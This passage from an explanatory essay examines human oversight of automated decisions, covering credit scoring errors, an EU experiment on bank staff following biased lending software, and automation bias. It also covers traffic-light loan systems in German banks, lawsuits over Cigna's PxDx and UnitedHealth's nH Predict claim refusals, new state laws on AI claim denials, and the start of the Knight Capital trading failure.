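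Huq proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would address concerns about fairness, privacy and discrimination. In the narrow statistical sense, a model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes. For example, about 6% of the people it gives a 6% risk of default should default. The car-loan experiment gives Huq's view some support, because the software chose loans with fewer defaults than those the underwriters chose. If every applicant could insist on an underwriter, some would have their risk predicted less accurately.

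Now suppose that the electrician never missed a payment, but her file contains two missed payments by another woman with the same name, so the scorecard gives her 580 points instead of 620. The model predicts that 100 of the 1,600 applicants who score 580, or one in 16, will default. Suppose 100 of the 1,600 have files with mistakes like hers and should have scored 620, where only one in 61 defaults. Fewer than two of these 100 people will default. If about 98 of the other 1,500 do, the total is 100, as the model predicted.

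The model is wrong about her even though it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is a property of the whole group, so a lender could test it every month without learning that some files contain false information. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about one consumer in twenty had credit report errors serious enough that they could lead to worse terms on products such as car loans.

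Huq's right is meant to cover more than statistical calibration, and he has a good reply. The electrician needs the bank to delete two entries and run the scorecard again, which software can do without a loan officer's opinion of her. Giving a person the first decision on every application would be a poor way to find such mistakes. If 100,000 applicants are refused and 5% have a serious error in their files, officers would read 95,000 files with no serious error and might add their own noise and prejudice. They might also miss most of the errors, because a false entry looks just like a true one.

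The electrician is the person most likely to recognise the mistake, so the cheapest safeguard is to show her the data and let her dispute it. That only works if someone examines the dispute properly. In *Automated Injustice* (2009), the National Consumer Law Center described how the big American credit bureaus reduced consumers' complaints to codes of two or three characters and sent them to the creditors. People handled these disputes without investigating them, and creditors often just compared the complaint with their own records, which could contain the same mistake. The electrician needs a reviewer who can look at evidence from outside the file, such as her bank statements, and has the authority to overrule the file. Today that usually means a person, but software agents might eventually do the job if they become good enough at weighing such evidence and a person still answers for the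 result.

Huq's proposal works less well for the original version of the applicant's case, in which she missed the payments because she was in hospital. Her file is accurate, so the bank has nothing to correct, and running the scorecard again gives 580. With her consent, the bank could add a field for illness, and then one for the next unusual circumstance someone reports. But it will only learn which fields are missing if applicants like her can explain their circumstances to someone who is allowed to take them into account.

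## Bank staff asked to oversee a biased recommendation system

A bank could give the electrician someone to hear her case by having an officer check each recommendation before it takes effect. Lawmakers hope the officer will also protect applicants from a biased model, and EU rules on human oversight rest partly on that hope. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether oversight provides this protection. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire. Some had help from software that discriminated by gender and nationality, and some from software built not to.

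### How the experiment worked

To get applicants whose behaviour they could observe, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. The first task represented a job, and participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The second represented a loan. Each person received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and an investment turned this into 300 units. They could then return any amount to the lender, and on average they returned 108 units.

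The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score taken from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. This is a rather weak kind of fairness, since income, for example, can act as a proxy for gender. The researchers had tried a more sophisticated correction, but it did not work well for both traits at once. Leaving out the two traits reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, although both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.

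That summer the professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third worked alone, a third used the fair system and a third used the generic one. Those with a system saw an overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs to show what had raised or lowered it. A banker using the generic system could therefore see that a woman had lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not, which is a clearer warning than most banks would give staff about their own model.

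The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers returned, so they had a financial reason to follow accurate advice even when it was discriminatory.

### Good and bad advice had the same influence

The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very often. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, whichever version they had, but those with software earned no more than those without it.

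Both systems still changed who the professionals chose. Without software, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although 51% of them had said they preferred male applicants. With the fair system, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

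A system that most people ignored could still reverse a bias. Suppose 100 officers each compare a man and a woman who are equally good applicants, and 53 choose the woman. If six of those 53 switch because of the software's recommendation, only 47 choose the woman. The bias has reversed, even though the other 94 officers made the same choice they would have made without the software.

Gaudeul and colleagues say they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software even when it is good, rather than automation bias. That describes the individual choices well, but it does not mean the women were safe from the generic system. The experiment had no group in which that system decided alone, but it would presumably have discriminated much more without the professionals, so they probably did weaken its bias. However, they weakened the fair system's influence just as much, and overseers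 protect applicants only if they resist bad advice more than good advice.

The researchers had recorded the professionals' own preferences beforehand, and these affected their choices to the same degree with or without software. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that a prejudiced officer might use unbiased grades to favour his own kind of applicant more precisely. They found no sign of this.

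Thirteen of the participants later volunteered for interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and said they would put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, reports that professionals "often" did this, but a sample of 13 volunteers cannot establish how often. Still, an officer would plausibly hesitate to challenge a discriminatory model that makes money for her bank. The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right.

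Participants in the experiment had a few euros at stake and did not risk a reprimand. An officer in a real bank who overrules the model may have to explain herself if the borrower defaults, so she may well follow it more often than the participants did.

### Why people make poor overseers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Some philosophers now call the resulting difficulty the control problem. A loan officer can't repeat a calculation that combines hundreds of facts, and even a highly motivated person can't watch for something rare for much more than half an hour. The officer also comes to trust a system that is nearly always right, and if she stops assessing loans herself, she gradually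 loses the skill needed to spot a bad one.

The problem gets worse as the system gets better, at least until its mistakes are so rare that they hardly matter. Staff stay alert when software is wrong half the time, but they have little reason to look closely when it is wrong once in 50 cases. Experience does not protect them much. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and new radiologists when an AI system suggested the wrong answer.

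Explanations can help, but they can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In another study that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A loan officer who reads "two missed payments" beside a refusal may think she understands the case, even though the file leaves out the important fact, such as a hospital stay.

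People also adjust advice that was already good enough. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They report in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, that students who could adjust the recommendations they received made them less accurate overall, though the loss was not statistically significant when the recommendation came from an algorithm. The students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct a large error. The study did not test bank staff, but a reviewer who behaved this way would be of little use to applicants affected by large errors.

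The students were more willing to use the algorithm, and more confident in their predictions, when they could adjust its recommendations. So being able to intervene can make people more comfortable with software without improving the results.

Some overseers know what is wrong but still can't act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers had the formal power to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

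### When a second opinion makes things worse

Whether a reviewer improves a model's decisions depends on how many errors she corrects and how many correct decisions she spoils. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors has fixed 50 cases. But she also reads the 900 files that the model got right, and if she wrongly overturns 50 of those, she has achieved nothing. That is only 5.6% of them. In general, her review reduces the number of errors only if:

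share of correct decisions she spoils < share of errors she corrects × error rate / (1 − error rate)

For a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors, this gives the following limits.

| Model's error rate | Correct decisions she can spoil before she does net harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |

As the model improves, the reviewer has to make fewer mistakes of her own for her review to be worthwhile. The control problem also makes her likely to get worse at finding the model's remaining errors.

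The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but neither the bank nor the applicant would. In the invented example of the electrician, the lender loses £9,000 on a default and earns £300 on a repaid loan. If its reviewer prevents one default, she can wrongly refuse 30 good applicants before the lender is worse off. The bank could then truthfully report that human review saves it money, even if the review does applicants more harm than good.

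In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI improved results when people were better on their own, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

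These findings are a reason not to assume that a loan officer using a good model must do better than the model alone. They don't justify taking the software away from officers, because the combinations did beat people working without AI. The experiments covered many kinds of task and used systems that are now several years old, but the more recent results from the lender in Zhejiang were similar. Its officers had the final say and reduced its profit on average.

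People can help in some cases even when they don't help on average. The suppliers with the slider, for example, helped when the model had little data on a customer. A bank might therefore do better by having its officers review only some of the files.

### Ambiguous cases in German banks

Many German banks have staff decide on consumer loans with recommendations from software, according to *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders, about loans of up to roughly a million euros. The banks' software combines the applicant's credit score, usually from SCHUFA, with the bank's own data and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation,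 and the case goes to a risk analyst, who looks at further facts and can decide largely independently of the software.

The error counts support using such a system. Suppose the same 1,000 decisions, with 100 errors, consist of 800 clear cases with 20 errors and 200 ambiguous cases with 80. The reviewer again corrects half the errors she sees, but she also wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions.

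| | Errors by the model alone | Errors if she reviews every file | Errors if she reviews only ambiguous files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear cases | 20 | 88 | 20 |
| 200 ambiguous cases | 80 | 52 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 72 |

The same person who does harm when she reviews every file does good when she reviews only a fifth of them. She would also have five times as long for each file. She has a job of her own to do instead of watching a machine that is nearly always right, and researchers on automation have long recommended this as a way around the control problem.

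The table is based on the assumption that she judges ambiguous cases as well as clear ones, but cases that are hard for a model can also be hard for a person, as complex loans were for the car lender's underwriters. She is most likely to help when a case is hard because the file lacks an important fact that she can find.

The best examples from the German banks involve facts the software did not take into account. One adviser recalled parents who applied for a mortgage while on parental leave. He would never have expected the bank to agree, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand. Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and distinguish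 it from deciding yellow cases because the employee, rather than the software, notices that something is wrong.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department would turn down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in that industry. A financial researcher had heard of a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling about it, even when everything else looked good. Some employees also overestimated what the software they were supposed to correct could do. They called it AI, although it followed fairly simple rules that the bank's management had set.

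*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where most of these researchers work, says the case study "clearly shows" that combining human judgement with automated processing adds real value. The interviews do not support such a strong claim. They show that people in the industry value human judgement, but many of these people make such judgements for a living, and the researchers did not compare the resulting loans with those the software would have made alone. Their examples do establish the narrower point that standard forms miss important facts that employees sometimes notice.

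A yellow light also depends on the software detecting that a case is uncertain, and the EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect the cases they can't handle. The electrician scored 580 against a cut-off of 600, so she might well get a yellow light and a phone call from an analyst. Another borrower who missed five payments during a longer stay in hospital would score much lower and get a red light. The software would rate her case as quite certain because it has no data about the hospital stay. She would have to rely on a front-desk adviser asking why she missed the payments, and if she applied online, there might be no adviser.

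### What an overseer needs

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have some means of intervening, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the authority to overrule them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm to the people affected. A bank influences those intentions whenever it sets targets. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing files has a reason not to look for problems in them. Doctors who sign off insurers' refusals in bulk may be in a similar position.

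The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment arguably had the first three. They were free to choose either applicant, they could see how gender had affected the grades, and no manager was there to object. They still treated the discriminatory advice the same as the fair advice. Banks should therefore not assume that giving staff an override button and an explanation of each score is enough.

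The EDPS suggests including examples of the system's past failures in training, because seeing failures reduces automation bias. It also suggests that an officer record her own view of a case before she sees the recommendation, so that the bank can tell when the software has changed her mind. Airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert, and shows them immediately whether they spotted one. A bank could similarly put files with known mistakes into an officer's queue. To work out whether her review helps, the bank would need to count both the mistakes she catches and the sound decisions she overturns.

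Without evidence that it works, human oversight can do damage by making people feel safe. Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies can adopt a doubtful system because somebody will supposedly catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. He was writing about governments, and a bank does not owe the public the same democratic justification. But a bank can similarly use an officer's signature to reassure its regulator, and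 the regulator could reasonably ask for the same evidence.

The officer who signs may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be held responsible for an outcome she had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, although accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention.

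The driver was clearly at fault, and a loan officer who never opens a file may be too. But if the officer has to confirm 200 refusals a day, other people set that workload and bought the model. Britain makes senior managers personally accountable for AI systems, which puts at least some of the responsibility on the people who make those choices. It also gives those managers a reason to check whether the officer's review works before an applicant is harmed.

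## Health insurance claims refused with the help of software

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Such a refusal contradicts the patient's own doctor, so regulators expect the reviewing doctor to read the records and form a judgement. Plaintiffs in two class-action lawsuits accuse insurers of leaving that judgement to software. One case concerns PxDx, a matching list used by Cigna, and the other nH Predict, a forecasting tool used by UnitedHealth. Neither case has reached trial, so the evidence is still mainly journalists' reporting, the plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' denials.

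### Cigna's matching list

Insurers usually have a nurse screen a doubtful claim before a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Reviewing a claim for a cheap test cost more than paying it, so Cigna paid.

Cigna reviewed some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed the diagnoses it would accept for particular tests and procedures. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged it for refusal if the diagnosis did not match. According to former employees, medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

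Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims with the help of software in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 80 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that no patient loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in the lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a machine-learning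 model, but a fixed list can still determine the outcome if the doctor adds no judgement of their own.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no *previous* deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at his records, so human review within the company was not enough to correct the mistake.

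Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but let two others continue, that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it broke a California law requiring physicians to decide what is medically necessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge also accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to allege that Cigna had used PxDx to refuse their claims. Patients who receive a refusal letter signed by a doctor have little chance of knowing which process produced it.

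Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Later that month, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other customers, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's forecast of a patient's stay

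The UnitedHealth case concerns care after a hospital stay for patients on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. A patient recovering from a serious illness may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer periodically reviews whether she still needs to be there. If it stops paying, she must leave or pay for the care herself.

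The company naviHealth has managed these reviews for UnitedHealth since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and what help she will need afterwards.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimates to prepare for the discharge of patients already in a facility and to help choose the dates on which they review each stay. A coordinator can approve more time but cannot refuse it, and must send doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says that only these doctors refuse care, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each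 patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, allege that the tool replaced the doctors' judgement. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) summarises their claims that UnitedHealth made employees follow the tool's estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that it knew the tool was inaccurate because appeals reversed over 90% of refusals. The plaintiffs also say that patients who won an appeal immediately received another refusal. The judge assumed these allegations were true to decide whether the case could continue, and has made no finding that they are.

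He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims are contractual and depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that one measure of their losses is how much they overpaid for their insurance because of the company's conduct. This measure treats the promise of a human decision as part of what customers paid for.

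On UnitedHealth's own account, the tool could still affect refusals without any doctor seeing its estimate, by changing when and how often stays are reviewed. Suppose a doctor wrongly ends 5% of stays at each review. A patient whose stay is reviewed once has a 5% chance of losing her cover by mistake, but with three reviews the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. UnitedHealth says the coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, so the size of this effect depends on how closely they follow the tool.

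In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also requires the company to disclose projected savings and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. UnitedHealth may keep the tool's source code, rules and data secret, which will make its accuracy harder to test. The order does not settle whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

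The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). One plaintiff, William Hull, has already died, and in July the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to replace him with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

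### What the new state laws require

California responded early with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It bars insurers from letting AI, algorithms or other software tools refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject in 2025, and several other states followed in 2026.

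The laws set different requirements for the person who refuses a claim. Some require only that a qualified person review the case or make the final decision, while others specify what that person must consider or require independent judgement. The table draws on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), a summary by Mondaq, and the Colorado sponsors' statement in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

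| State and law | Status | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, HB 1271 | Enacted March 2026 | Review the medical record before software alone can reduce a claim on grounds of medical necessity |
| Colorado, HB26-1139 | Signed in 2026 | Make the final decision after a review, if AI recommends refusal |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | In force since July 2026 | Make the refusal as a qualified reviewer or clinical peer; AI cannot be the sole basis |
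| Georgia, SB 444 | Takes effect January 2027 | Take part in the review as a clinical peer, whose judgement AI cannot supersede |
| California, SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | Consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, then decide |
| Washington, SB 5395 | In force since June 2026 | Evaluate the clinical issues using the same three kinds of information |
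| Utah, SB 319 | Takes effect January 2027 | Exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Reviewing a case is different from exercising independent judgement, because a doctor can read the whole file and still defer to the software. Mondaq draws this distinction between proposals in two states, none of which had become law by July 2026. An Oklahoma bill would require a qualified person to review AI decisions but would let that person rely on the output, while two Pennsylvania bills would require the reviewer's judgement to be independent of it.

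Even a review requirement can have some effect if it specifies what the reviewer must read. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors never opened the files, so a duty to read the medical record would have ruled out signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. Independent judgement is a higher standard, but it is harder to verify, as with bank staff who sign off on a score. Utah's wording is unusually broad because "any other source" would cover recommendations from colleagues as well as computers.

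Several of these laws would still not cover the systems that made the issue famous. The Iowa, Utah and Washington rules apply to prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, whereas PxDx reviewed claims after treatment. A company could also argue that a fixed matching list is not AI, though this would not help it in California, where the law covers other software too. State insurance rules generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, or to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the individual patient and to have a qualified health professional review a refusal made on medical grounds. UnitedHealth says it does both.

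### Why a machine may approve but not refuse

These laws mostly let insurers use software to approve a claim but require that a person make any decision to refuse one. Rep. Sheila Lieder, a sponsor of the Colorado bill, said that AI could speed up approvals but "cannot be used exclusively to deny coverage".

The obvious justification is that the two mistakes do different kinds of harm. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment usually loses money, but a patient who is wrongly refused one may lose her chance of recovery, and a successful appeal months later may not restore it. This argument is strongest for prior authorisation and nursing care, and weaker for PxDx, where the patient had already had the test and faced a bill of a few hundred dollars. Wrong approvals can also harm patients, since some unnecessary treatments are dangerous, and other customers eventually pay for the useless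 ones.

A better reason to require a doctor for refusals is that someone should answer for the decision. An approval by software follows the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, who has examined her and is responsible for that recommendation, whereas a refusal by software overrides the only medical judgement anyone has made. If only a doctor can refuse, a named professional must disagree with another professional and give reasons. This argument applies less well to lending, because nobody with comparable expertise has recommended that the bank give the electrician her loan.

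Another of the Colorado sponsors, Senator Lisa Cutter, said it was "inhumane" to let machines make decisions that can dramatically affect a person's life. That would be an odd reason to treat automatic refusals differently from automatic approvals, since approving an operation also affects a patient's life dramatically.

The rule can delay decisions on requests that the software does not approve. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a week and software approves 800 immediately. A doctor who spends 15 minutes on each of the other 200 needs 50 hours. If she works 40 hours, either 40 patients wait until the following week or she spends only 12 minutes on each request. The insurer can hire another doctor, but as long as the law requires only a review, the insurer can also keep shortening the reviews.

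In Cigna's process, as ProPublica describes it, a doctor signed every refusal, so the company could say that software never refused a claim. The signature may even have made matters worse for patients, because it suggested that a doctor had considered their case. People tend to defer to software even when they have time to question it, and these doctors reportedly had almost no time to do so.

Proper review makes refusals expensive, which is an advantage even if doctors' judgement is no better than software's. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so most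 of these refusals would probably not have been worth making if a doctor had had to read every file. Cigna would then have kept paying for some unnecessary tests at its customers' expense.

### Is the insurer's incentive the real problem?

The strongest objection to these laws is that they regulate whether software or a doctor makes the decision, when the insurer saves money by refusing a claim either way. The doctors who review claims work for the insurer, which can set their targets and workloads. Under pressure to save money, they may refuse as many patients as software would.

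Some of the Cigna evidence supports this. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in creating PxDx, explained the economics of refusal to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. It also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. According to ProPublica's follow-up report, Cigna said that it passed any savings on to its clients, which include employers that pay for their own workers' care, but gave no evidence of how much. If it did pass the savings on, its incentive to refuse claims was less direct, though it could still win business by keeping employers' costs down.

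Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PxDx, defended it by arguing that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He has a point. Doctors and clinics often earn more when they provide more treatment, and some of what they recommend is unnecessary, so a high refusal rate does not prove bad motives.

But the incentive alone can't explain why Cigna used to pay for the nerve test without question, because the company would have liked to save money before 2014 too. PxDx contributed to the harm by making it cheap to act on that motive. Even accurate software can do this kind of harm, since an office of clerks with a printed list could have had much the same effect if they had been cheap enough.

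The two explanations call for different remedies. If the software makes poor medical judgements, insurers need better models or reviewers who can correct its mistakes. If insurers want too many refusals, the remedy is to change how they pay and assess reviewers, penalise wrong refusals, or give the final decision to doctors who do not work for the insurer, like the one who ruled for van Terheyden.

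### Evidence that could separate the two

*Refusal of Recovery*, a Senate staff report cited in the UnitedHealth discovery order, found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rate rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This suggests that the software increased refusals, but UnitedHealth had introduced a new contractor and a new tool together, and both were already in place in 2020. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in these years. The increase could reflect the tool, naviHealth's management or tougher instructions to staff. The figures also don't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

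naviHealth's other work may offer a better comparison. The company also manages stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If refusals rose just as much there as in skilled nursing facilities, the tool would be an unlikely cause. If they rose only in nursing facilities, the company's general desire to save money would be a less likely explanation. The magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at those hospitals because the tool was not in use there. That makes sense in a contract dispute, but a comparison with hospitals where the tool was not used would help show what effect it had.

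The success rate of appeals doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong, because patients don't challenge every refusal. About one in five refusals of prior authorisation in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans led to an appeal, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported. Patients therefore appealed about 20 of every 100 refusals and won 16. The number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 16, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 96, if they were all wrong. The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit has the same problem. Patients with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal.

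Independent doctors can check insurers' decisions by re-examining a random sample. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this with refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made during one week in June 2019. Its 2022 report found that about 13% of the refused requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. An insurer could run the same check before and after introducing software, and include approvals. Inaccurate software should produce both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, whereas pressure to save money should produce mainly wrong refusals. The check can't fully separate the two causes, because an insurer trying to save money can set a strict cut-off in its software.

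An insurer could also hide the software's recommendation from its doctors in a random selection of cases. If the doctors refused fewer justified requests without it, the recommendation was influencing them. If they refused just as many, their own habits or incentives would be a more likely cause of those refusals. Comparing plans in which the insurer keeps the savings with plans it only administers for employers would test the effect of the financial incentive more directly, provided the patients and coverage rules were similar.

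In January 2026, Medicare began the WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had required prior authorisation for few services. Under the pilot, private technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Providers can skip the advance request, but their claims are then reviewed before payment. Software may support an approval, but a qualified clinician must make any refusal.

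The government pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality measures. WISeR follows the same asymmetry as the state laws, but it also gives the companies that employ the reviewers a direct financial reason to refuse. Researchers can compare the six states with others to see whether refusals, successful appeals and patients' health change. But if refusals turn out to be too frequent, they won't know whether the software or the payment is responsible, because the companies in all six states have both. Medicare could find out by paying some companies a flat fee for the same work.

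## Knight Capital and the control of automated trading

A stockbroker's software sends orders too fast for a person to approve each one. Even the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal, which is too short to read a patient's file, would be far too long. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of such software for about 45 minutes and completed almost 1,500 trades a second. The unwanted trades cost Knight more than $460 million.

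Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the case. The order that settled it, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes in detail what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

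### How the old code started trading

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It was supposed to stop once the customer had all 1,000.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that made SMARS use the new code. Years earlier, the same flag had switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

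Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

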